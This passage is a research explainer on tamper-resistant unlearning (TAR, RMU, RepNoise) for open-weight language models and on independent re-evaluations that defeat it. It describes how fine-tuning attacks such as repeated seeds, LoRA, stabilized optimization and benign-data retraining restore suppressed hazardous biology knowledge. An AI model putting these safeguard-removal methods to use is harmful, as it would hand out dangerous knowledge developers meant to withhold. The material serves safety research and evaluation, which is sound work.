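The attacks train on 80% of the topic text, and TAR computes ℒ_TR on the other 20%. The split matters because an attack could lower the loss on passages it trained on just by memorizing them, while the defender cares about knowledge that carries over to other text. Tamirisa and colleagues also cite earlier meta-learning experiments in which performance was worse without such a split.

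### The first-order shortcut

The fourth step hides a difficulty. TAR measures the loss at the attacked weights but has to change the starting weights, and a change in the starting weights also changes every later step of the attack. Suppose the attack is a single gradient step of size α on the attacker's loss ℒ_att, so that it ends at θ′ = θ − α∇ℒ_att(θ). By the chain rule, the exact gradient for the defender is

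$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = \big(I - \alpha H\big)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. *H* contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss, which measure how changing any one weight affects the gradient for any other. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Software can multiply by *H* without writing it out, but a 64-step attack needs one such factor for each step, and the computation has to keep track of the whole sequence of steps.

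First-order MAML and TAR both replace the bracketed term with the identity matrix *I*. TAR computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack would add the same change to any starting weights.

The shortcut can be badly wrong. Suppose a model has one weight θ, the attacker's loss is θ²/2, and the step size α is 0.1. Each step of the attack multiplies the weight by 0.9, so after 64 steps only about a thousandth of the starting value remains. Moving the starting point by 1 then moves the end point by about 0.001. The exact gradient includes this factor of 0.001, while the shortcut replaces it with 1. The shortcut can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of changing the starting weights, precisely in the directions where the attacker recovers most easily.

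One reason to drop the second derivatives is that doing so has worked before. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, it made network computation roughly 33% faster and barely affected accuracy on an image classification benchmark. But *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) points out that this shortcut gives an estimate of the true gradient with an irreducible bias.

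Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, offer a partial explanation of the shortcut's success. They approximate the loss after a short attack, or in their case a short period of useful learning, by its behavior near the starting point. For one step of TAR's simulated attack, the same approximation gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(\theta)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(\theta)$$

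The defender can reduce this by lowering the first term, which makes the model worse at the forbidden topic before any attack. The defender can also find weights where the two gradients point in similar directions, so that the dot product is large and the attacker's own step pushes the model toward what the defender wants. Strictly speaking, tamper resistance comes from the dot product, whose exact gradient has two parts. The shortcut keeps one of them.

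So the shortcut retains some information about the attack's path, at least for short attacks with small steps. Whether this holds over 64 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model has to be tested by experiment, and the support for TAR comes much more from its experiments than from this mathematics.

### Making the simulated attacks affordable

TAR should resist attacks of many lengths. The obvious way to train for this is to simulate a separate attack of each length from 1 to 64 steps, which would take 2,080 fine-tuning steps for each outer update, or about 1.6 million over all of training.

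Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by reusing the intermediate steps of a single 64-step attack. The weights after step 8, for example, are also the result of an 8-step attack on the same data. One run therefore provides attacks of all 64 lengths, and the total falls to 750 × 64 = 48,000 steps. They save more computation by measuring the loss only at some of the steps, such as every fourth one. The drawback is that the attacks in each batch are closely related, so they are less varied than 64 separate attacks would be.

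Memory was the other constraint. First-order meta-learning on a small model can average the losses from several points and compute one gradient at the end, but this requires keeping the intermediate results for every point in memory. TAR instead computes the gradient at each point and adds it to a running total. While an attack runs, it also moves the outer loop's optimizer, which stores extra numbers for every weight, off the graphics processors. These changes let training fit on eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

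### Why TAR maximizes entropy

MLAC hinders the attacker by maximizing the attacker's loss. For a language model, this is the next-token cross-entropy loss, and maximizing it is a form of gradient ascent, which can make training diverge. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama 3, training diverged under a variety of settings until they capped the loss.

Even with a cap, the simulated attacks recovered after the first few steps. The defender learned to raise the attacker's loss greatly during those steps, but the loss stayed low later in the attack. This partly satisfies the objective, which averages over points on the attack path, but it gives no protection against an attacker who continues past the first few steps.

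TAR instead maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions. If the model gives probability *p*_v to each token *v* in its vocabulary, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

and ℒ_TR is −*S*, averaged over the tokens in the text. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, whatever the right answer may be. Consider a vocabulary of four tokens. A model that gives 0.97 to a wrong token and 0.01 to each of the others, including the right one, has a cross-entropy of 4.6 but an entropy of only 0.17. A model that gives 0.25 to all four has a cross-entropy and an entropy of 1.39. Maximizing cross-entropy favors the first model, which is confidently wrong, and maximizing entropy favors the second, which has no idea.

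Confident errors can reveal the correct answer. Henderson and colleagues had already encountered this problem in their two-way classification task, where a model with maximum loss always picks the wrong label, so an attacker only has to swap the labels. They corrected for it by letting the simulated attacker readjust the model's outputs before measuring the loss. An entropy objective removes the problem because it doesn't reward any particular wrong answer.

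Entropy also has a maximum, which it reaches when the model gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, that maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The cross-entropy of this uniform guess is also 11.8, whichever token comes next. If the defender could keep entropy at its maximum throughout the attack, the attacker's loss would stay at 11.8.

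Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biology text for 1,000 steps, far more than the 64 steps used in training. The attacker's loss fell at first but never went below 7, and it stopped improving after about 200 steps. The same attack on a model protected with LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to reach the loss range where knowledge usually comes back.

A loss of 7 corresponds to a perplexity of *e*⁷, or about 1,100, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,100 equally likely tokens. A model that knew no biology would do far better, because most of the words in a biology paper are ordinary English and it could still predict many of them. TAR has evidently disrupted the model's predictions whenever biology comes up, rather than cleanly removing its knowledge of biology, and this kind of fine-tuning doesn't repair the disruption. As with RMU, the knowledge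 may still be in the weights.

The comparison with the adapted MLAC also gives some support for the entropy loss. On biology, average post-attack accuracy was 50.6% for MLAC and 35.2% for TAR. MLAC also damaged general knowledge more, scoring 49.1% on MMLU against TAR's 54.7%. However, the two methods may differ in more than the loss, so the entropy loss may not explain the whole gap.

For refusal training, TAR swaps entropy for a loss that rewards the attacked model for still preferring refusals to harmful answers.

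### What each part contributes

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of TAR with parts missing. In the revised paper, average post-attack accuracy on WMDP biology was 61.6% without the adversarial second stage and 35.2% with it. Leaving out random mapping instead raised accuracy before any attack from 28.1% to 47.3%. An earlier version of the paper, with a somewhat different set of attacks, has figures for more variants:

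| Variant | MMLU, related subjects left out | WMDP biology before attacks | WMDP biology after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Adversarial stage only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Both, without the residual-stream penalty | 49.6% | 26.6% | 38.7% |
| Both, with λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 40.8% |
| Full TAR, with λ_TR = 4 | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

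The two stages seem to do different jobs. Random mapping, the first stage, lowers accuracy to about the level of guessing, but most of the lost accuracy returns under attack. The adversarial stage alone lowers accuracy only to 47.3%, but attacks on average recover none of the loss. Perhaps the second stage mainly makes whatever suppression the model already has resistant to attack, in which case a better first stage would be an easy way to improve TAR.

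Raising the weight λ_TR makes the model better protected but less useful. Increasing it from 1 to 4 lowered post-attack accuracy by 9.5 points and the MMLU score by 7.6 points. Without the residual-stream penalty, the model was both less capable and easier to attack.

Training against longer simulated attacks tended to protect models for longer. Tamirisa and colleagues trained models against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then fine-tuned each on biology text for 1,000 steps. In every case the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau before dropping, and the plateau tended to be higher and last longer when the simulated attacks had been longer. Henderson and colleagues had seen the same pattern with BERT-tiny. Sixty-four steps was a compromise between resistance and the amount of computation required, so a developer with more computing power might get more resistance from the same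 method.

The choice of simulated attacks mattered at least as much as their length. An early version of TAR trained only against attacks on biology text, and an attack that combined harmless text with biology text brought its accuracy back to 63.9%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of that attack to the training, the 1,000-step version reached only 24.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. They take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it also suggests that TAR's resistance may not extend to kinds of attack missing from its training. For example, all the simulated attacks update the full set of weights, and the finished models remained vulnerable to LoRA.

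## What the TAR tests reported and what repeat tests found

TAR trains a model against simulated 64-step attacks, so the important test is whether the finished model also resists longer or different kinds of attack. In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on their biology model and 24 each on their chemistry and cybersecurity models. Attacks lasted 500 steps by default. They differed in their training text, the size and timing of their updates, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and whether they updated all the weights or used LoRA. Each attack ran three times with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training text.

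The table compares TAR with RMU on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%. Each score after the attacks is an average over all the attacks in that domain.

| Domain | Undefended | RMU before attacks | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

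Before the attacks, the two methods performed about equally well. In biology, the attacks restored 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed but only 17% of what TAR had removed. In chemistry, TAR's average accuracy didn't rise. Two of the biology attacks used hazardous text from a collection that TAR had never trained on, and the TAR model still scored 24% after both, so its resistance wasn't specific to the passages in its training data.

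TAR reduces general knowledge much more than RMU does. With related subjects left out, the undefended model scored 67.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.8% for RMU and 54.7% for the TAR biology model. The three TAR models lost an average of 10.6 points.

People also download open models to fine-tune them for harmless purposes, and a safeguard that prevented this would remove much of the benefit of releasing weights. To test whether TAR allows it, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts. The biology model's score on MMLU economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry model gained 4.2 points in economics, and its WMDP chemistry score did not rise.

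Economics is an easy case, because its texts contain hardly any biology or chemistry. When TAR resisted an attack, the model usually lost general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this the attacker's problem, but they warn that it also affects honest users whose data include text on the forbidden topic. A medical school that fine-tuned the biology model on its course material might break the model.

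### What an average over attacks can hide

The biology average of 35.2% combines very different results. After 17 of the 26 attacks, the TAR model scored 28% or less, and after one more it scored 30%. After the other eight, it scored between 43% and 68%. These eight included both LoRA attacks, after which it scored 62% and 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge the weakness to LoRA, which is serious because LoRA takes little compute and someone with little hardware would probably try it first. The chemistry and cybersecurity models did better, and neither averaged more than 38% after any attack.

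The average is a poor measure of security because an attacker can choose the method that works best. Suppose nine out of ten attacks leave a model's score at 25% and one restores it to 70%. The average is 29.5%, which looks like near-total protection. Adding ten more variants of the failed attacks lowers the average to about 27%, although the model is no safer. A second defense that holds every attack to 40% has a worse average, but the best attack on it reaches only 40%, compared with 70% on the first model.

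In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) criticized the first version of the TAR paper for using an average over 28 biology attacks as its headline figure. Twenty of those attacks fine-tuned the model on the same biology text with different settings. Only two used LoRA, the most effective attack, so it made up 7% of the average. In the revised set, 20 of the 26 attacks still fine-tune on that text.

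The average is still useful for comparing defenses. None of the 26 attacks left the RMU model below 54%, so an attacker could succeed with almost any method. Most of those methods failed against TAR, which is good evidence that TAR makes a model harder to attack, but it doesn't show that an attacker who can try several methods will fail.

### Running the same attacks again

Qi and colleagues came from Princeton and Google. Xiangyu Qi had led the 2023 study of how few examples it takes to remove refusals, and Peter Henderson, a senior member of the group, had led the work on self-destructing models. They tested the biology models that Tamirisa and colleagues had released, using only fine-tuning attacks, the kind of tampering that TAR is meant to resist.

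Qi and colleagues began with three attacks from the first version of the TAR paper, each 1,000 steps long. According to that paper, two had failed completely and the third had brought the model to about 45%. They ran each attack five times with the original code, changing only the random order of the training text. The published figures fell within the range of the new results, so the original measurements were reproducible. But for each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%.

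An attacker can run an attack repeatedly, test each resulting model on public questions and keep the best one. If an attack works in one run out of five, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The extra runs take little compute. Qi and colleagues estimate that each of these runs took less than 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Pretraining Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so one run used around a millionth as much compute.

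The attacks also generally became steadier and more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used public library. A researcher who writes custom attack code can therefore overestimate a defense without noticing, because a weak attack and a strong safeguard both produce a low score.

In the MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion. TAR made the model more resistant than a model with no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded under some initializations and failed under others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because a single success is enough to produce a model that people can misuse.

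### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results at 1,000 steps varied, and traced the problem to their data-loading library, which had replaced the random seeds they chose with a default. As a result, the test attacks presented the training text only in orders that had also occurred during TAR's own training, so the attacks were only partly new.

With the fault fixed, the TAR team repeated one 1,000-step attack five times. In all five runs, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps, then the runs diverged. The team reports the same pattern for nearly all its attacks. It then shortened the standard attack from 1,000 steps to 500, averaged every result over three seeds, and claimed resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. The longest attacks in the first version had run for 5,000 steps.

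The narrower claim of resistance at 500 steps has decent support. The result didn't depend on a lucky ordering of the data, and 500 steps is almost eight times the length of the attacks TAR trained against. But Tamirisa and colleagues chose 500 after seeing where the protection began to fail. The limit also does little to deter an attacker, because running 1,000 steps would only double a very small computing bill.

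Qi and colleagues accept limited claims in principle, and cite the certification of safes as an example. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time. The revised TAR claim now specifies a time, but its list of tools would have to exclude LoRA, one of the most common fine-tuning tools.

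### Why the attacks were failing

To find out how TAR was stopping some of the attacks, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each step. In attacks that TAR often resisted, the loss rose sharply at the start, and the gradients in those first steps were extremely large. The researchers suspect that these gradients change the weights so much that the model breaks, leaving the attacker trying to teach biology to a damaged model.

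A model with a single weight *w* shows how a large gradient can do this. Let the attacker's loss be *cw*²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 0, and let the step size be 0.1. The gradient is *cw*, so each step changes the weight to

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - 0.1\,c)\,w$$

If *c* is 1, a weight of 10 moves to 9, then 8.1, and approaches the minimum. If *c* is 50, the same weight jumps to −40 and then to 160, and the loss grows sixteenfold with every step. Each step heads toward the minimum but goes far past it. With *c* still at 50 and a step size of 0.01, the weight would go from 10 to 5 to 2.5. Real optimizers rescale gradients in more complicated ways, so this only illustrates the general problem.

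Unstable early training is a familiar problem in machine learning. When Qi and colleagues used routine methods to prevent it, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. The attack then recovered most of the lost biology accuracy in every run, with either version of the training code and no noticeable increase in computation.

The result of the modified attack is stronger evidence than the reruns with new seeds, because Qi and colleagues first worked out why the defense might be succeeding and then designed the attack to test that explanation. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first few steps, because the modified attack also behaved differently later in training.

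Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the early part of the attack differently. In an attack they examined closely, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed near its maximum for about the first 200 steps. TAR trains for maximum entropy, so they take this as clear evidence that the method works as intended. Both accounts can be right. TAR rewards any starting weights from which the simulated attacks end in high-entropy predictions, and weights that cause a destructive first update would qualify. None of the six simulated biology attacks took precautions against unstable early steps, so TAR's training did not favor defenses that would survive such precautions.

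Qi and colleagues ran their stabilized attack for 1,000 steps, while the 26 revised attacks ran for 500 steps and didn't include it. The claim about hundreds of steps therefore hasn't been tested against the attack most likely to refute it. Adding stabilized attacks to TAR's training might help, as adding a missing attack did once before, but the defender would still be reacting to the most recently discovered attack.

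### Was the knowledge gone?

The first TAR biology model, released in August 2024, scored 24.0% on the standard WMDP biology test. That test presents each question as plain text and takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the chat format that Llama 3's Instruct models normally receive. The model then tended to reply in sentences, so they had both GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) and human readers identify the option it had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45% with no change to the weights.

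The standard test leaves out the special marker that Llama 3 uses for the start of a text. Adding it raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%, with the answer still read off the letter probabilities, so the original score was a very poor measure of what the model knew.

Tamirisa and colleagues announced on October 14, 2024 that they had found the cause in their retain data. A dataset of instructions and answers, included to preserve the model's general abilities, contained a significant amount of biology from the forbidden topic, so TAR had been both suppressing and preserving this knowledge. The contaminated data taught the model to follow instructions, which may be why the knowledge appeared in the chat format.

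TAR's developers removed the contaminated data and trained a second model with the same method. Its biology score stayed between 24% and 28% in all four formats that Qi and colleagues tried, so the format problem seems to have come from a mistake in the data rather than a flaw in TAR. But that mistake doesn't explain the fine-tuning results, because the reruns that exceeded 60% were on the second model.

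Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the second model on retain-set text alone, which restored much of its WMDP biology accuracy. They argue that if training had removed the knowledge, fine-tuning on text without it shouldn't bring it back.

The argument is good, but this retain set is not an ideal test of it. The set consisted of about 42,000 passages that a filter selected as relevant to biology and a language model then labeled as something other than cell biology. Some of the passages could easily be relevant to WMDP questions. However, the whole set is about 11 million tokens, which is very little text for learning expert biology from scratch. The recovery also depended on how the attack was run, since the TAR model stayed at 24% after each of two 500-step attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried with the same kind of text.

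In some runs, fine-tuning the biology model on biology text also recovered its accuracy on the WMDP chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Papers on cell biology don't teach cybersecurity, so the model must have kept its knowledge of cybersecurity while being unable to use it. TAR disrupted that knowledge by accident, but its recovery makes it more plausible that the model had kept its biology knowledge too.

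### Damage that MMLU missed

The original evaluation used MMLU to measure how much TAR reduces a model's general capabilities. Qi and colleagues tested both released biology models more broadly and found a much larger loss. They ran the questions with and without the beginning-of-text token, and the table gives the better result.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
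| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The TAR models solved fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a much worse result than their loss of about 10 points on MMLU would suggest. This is probably because GSM8K requires a model to write out a solution, while MMLU only requires it to pick a letter, and the TAR models often produced strings of unrelated words and symbols. The second model was also very sensitive to prompt format. Its programming score fell from 21.1% to zero when the prompt included the start-of-text marker.

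Answers to ordinary biology questions also got worse. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and the second model frequently answered with nonsense. Some loss was predictable because the forget set contained so much general biology. More troublingly, the last row of the table shows that both TAR models complied with harmful requests far more often than the original, perhaps because the new training had partly erased the refusals Meta had trained into it. A developer who added TAR to keep people from learning about biological weapons could end up releasing a model that is more likely to help with other kinds of harm.

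The resistance results need to be weighed against the damage to the model, since overwriting the weights with noise would also make it resist attacks. TAR leaves the model far more capable than noise would, but these scores show more damage than the MMLU figures did.

### RepNoise in the same re-evaluation

Qi and colleagues ran similar tests on RepNoise, using the defended version of Llama-2-7b-chat Rosati and colleagues had released. The original code always presented the attack data in the same order. With that order, Qi and colleagues reproduced the low harmfulness scores Rosati and colleagues had reported. They then shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (which control the size of the updates), the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. With the public training library, RepNoise gave no visible protection.

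Qi and colleagues also found mistakes in the original evaluation. About 75% of the test questions had also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attacks, and the attack code spent part of its training on filler tokens. Because RepNoise was only meant to resist attack data similar to its own training data, they built new attack and test sets from the same source, without any overlap. The defended and undefended models again showed no significant difference, so RepNoise failed even against the kind of attack it was meant to resist.

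Qi and colleagues restored much of the RepNoise model's harmful question-answering by fine-tuning it on 100 examples that contained no harmful questions or answers. They tried two such sets. This experiment is cleaner than the one with TAR's retain set, because the examples couldn't have taught the model the harmful answers it went on to give. RepNoise was supposed to remove the harmful information that fine-tuning could use, but evidently enough of it survived.

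In 2026, Hossain and colleagues still described the field as in "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", with research groups using different attacks, threat models and metrics. They ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, including versions with added defenses, and found that current defenses applied before release largely failed.

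## How retraining brings suppressed knowledge back

Fine-tuning undoes RMU, and in repeat tests it often undid TAR and RepNoise too. These results don't show how much retraining an attacker needs or where the recovered knowledge comes from. The model may have relearned the facts from the attacker's data. In that case the unlearning worked, and the attacker gained little, because someone who already has the dangerous text has less need of the model. But the facts may have stayed in the weights, in which case a developer who releases the model also releases knowledge they believe they have removed.

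### How little retraining it takes

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn WMDP biology with eight methods, saving eight versions of the model during each training run. They added the second TAR model from Tamirisa and colleagues, for a total of 65 models, and attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two perturbed its activations, one removed 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, either fully or with LoRA.

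Seven of the methods were gradient difference, RMU with and without latent adversarial training, RepNoise, ELM, representation rerouting (RR) and TAR. The eighth, PB&J (pullback and project), looks for projections of the model's activations that most reduce its performance on the forget set while hardly changing its outputs on other text. The table shows the best version of the model for each method. The fifth column is the share of the lost biology accuracy that the best tampering attack restored, calculated from the rounded scores.

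| Method | WMDP biology before attacks | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Lost accuracy restored | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
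| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 | 0.85 |

Tampering restored at least 70% of the knowledge removed by every method except TAR. ELM, which had removed the most knowledge in its developers' comparison on this model, lost all of its effect. Apart from TAR, RMU held up best, and latent adversarial training didn't help it here.

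Prompt attacks achieved much less. They raised the RR model's accuracy by only two points, so someone who tested it only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of full and LoRA fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

Che and colleagues say they fine-tuned with at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples, but four of the nine runs they list used 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples. Even 400 examples, at 512 tokens each, contain only about 200,000 tokens. A single gradient step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That step used 64 biology papers from the non-hazardous retain set, so it is unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of hazardous facts.

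### What TAR's resistance cost

TAR looks like the exception, since tampering raised its accuracy only to 36%. But its MT-Bench score was 1.2, which means that the model could hardly hold a conversation. Che and colleagues' unlearning score combines the two sides of this trade. If *W* is a model's accuracy on WMDP biology and *A* its general ability, the score for an unlearned model *M*′ made from an original model *M* is

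$$S(M') = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[A(M) - A(M')\big]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

The numerator is the hazardous knowledge lost minus the general ability lost. The denominator is the most hazardous knowledge a model could lose by falling to the level of guessing. A perfect method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. General ability is a weighted average:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{MMLU} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{AGIEval} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{MT-Bench}/10$$

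MT-Bench gets half the weight because it is the only one of the three that measures fluency.

The original model scored 0.64 on MMLU, 0.41 on AGIEval and 0.78 on MT-Bench (after division by ten), so its general ability, *A*, is 0.6525. The RR model scored 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76, which gives an *A* of 0.6425. It lost 0.44 in biology accuracy and 0.01 in general ability, so its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96. The TAR model scored 0.54, 0.31 and 0.12, which gives an *A* of 0.2725. It lost 0.42 in biology accuracy and 0.38 in general ability, so its unlearning score is (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45 = 0.09. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" for this reason.

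That judgment may be too harsh. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the second released TAR model lost only 1.5 points on MT-Bench, perhaps because they used a different prompt format. With that loss instead of 6.6 points, TAR's unlearning score would be about 0.66. Every other method except gradient difference would still score higher.

The unlearning score also doesn't measure how well a method holds up under attack. RR and ELM get nearly perfect scores, although a short fine-tuning run restored almost everything they had suppressed. A developer who picked a method by this score would get a safeguard that is good for a model behind an API but very weak for a model with open weights.

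### Hidden or deleted

Fast recovery suggests that the model never lost the knowledge, but doesn't prove it. If a model regains its accuracy in 50 steps, nobody knows how many steps a model that had lost the knowledge would need. Four of Che and colleagues' nine fine-tuning runs also used the forget set, so some of the recovered accuracy could be new learning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of deletion. Take a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and *U* the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

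$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition imagines a world in which the correct answer was 1949 and the model learned that instead. If unlearning deletes the fact, the final weights in that world shouldn't differ in any predictable way from the weights in this one.

Suppose both years are equally likely. An attack that always recovers the right year from the unlearned weights shows that they contain one full bit of information about it. An attack that is right 90% of the time shows that they contain at least 0.53 bits. An attack that is right half the time does no better than guessing, but this doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better attack might still extract it.

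Nobody can repeat pretraining in a world with a different history, so Deeb and Roger estimate the information with a contest. The developer unlearns a collection of facts that are independent of one another, meaning that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last. A random split then divides the collection into a training part *T* and a test part *V*. The attacker gets the unlearned weights and the facts in *T*, and tries to recover the facts in *V*. The best unlearning method is the one that leaves the strongest attacker with the lowest accuracy:

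$$U^* = \arg\min_U\; \max_{\text{attack}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(V,\,T)} \Big[\text{accuracy}_V\big(\text{attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

Deeb and Roger's own attack is to fine-tune on *T*. One of their datasets contains 20th-century events and their dates. Training a model on the fact that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 gives it no information about when *Pac-Man* came out. If the model can date *Pac-Man* after such training but not before, the date must already have been stored in its weights.

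### What the test found

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested three collections of facts from pretraining: the dated events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated fields, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they filtered them aggressively, from 3,260 to 785. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on the other 157. They presented the facts as plain sentences for unlearning but as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since a method that deletes a fact should delete it in every format.

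They tried RMU, gradient difference and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. For the main results, they set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They then computed a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

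The denominator also uses a retrained model because practice with multiple-choice questions could improve any model's score. For example, if the original model reached 70% after retraining and the unlearned model reached 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%. A model that only guessed would score 25%, giving a recovery rate of 36%, so the scale doesn't start at zero.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining often worked even when unlearning used no retain loss. The methods can evidently damage a model badly without deleting the facts they target.

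The argument depends on the facts being independent, so Deeb and Roger checked that retraining a model on some of them doesn't teach it the others. They used random names and birth years that no model could have seen in pretraining, trained an ordinary Llama 3 on four fifths of these birthdays, and tested it on the rest. The best score was 31.2%. This is consistent with guessing, because it was the highest of several results and chance alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points on 157 questions.

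They also built a harder case, in which a model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others. They taught the model all the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning never changed the first half, so the facts had to remain there. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%.

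### Facts that a model learned by fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on all the invented birthdays, unlearned them and ran the usual test. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods may have removed most of the information.

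Duplicate names in an earlier version of the dataset nearly hid this result. A few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the facts after every method. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared for these two methods.

They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model in a shallow way that later training easily reverses, while pretraining stores facts more deeply. This is a guess, since they tested only one such dataset. But it matters for other studies because some unlearning benchmarks fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. Those benchmarks may greatly overstate how thoroughly a method would remove knowledge from pretraining, the source of most of a model's hazardous knowledge.

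Deeb and Roger acknowledge several limits of their test. It takes a lot of compute, since each result requires many fine-tuning runs. It could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering the facts in *T* might then not uncover those in *V*. It also needs independent facts, which rules out skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Much dangerous expertise is probably closer to a skill than to a list of dates. Safety may also not require deletion, because knowledge that is hidden well enough would be safe too, but researchers have often overestimated how well a model's knowledge is hidden.

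### The same test in 2026

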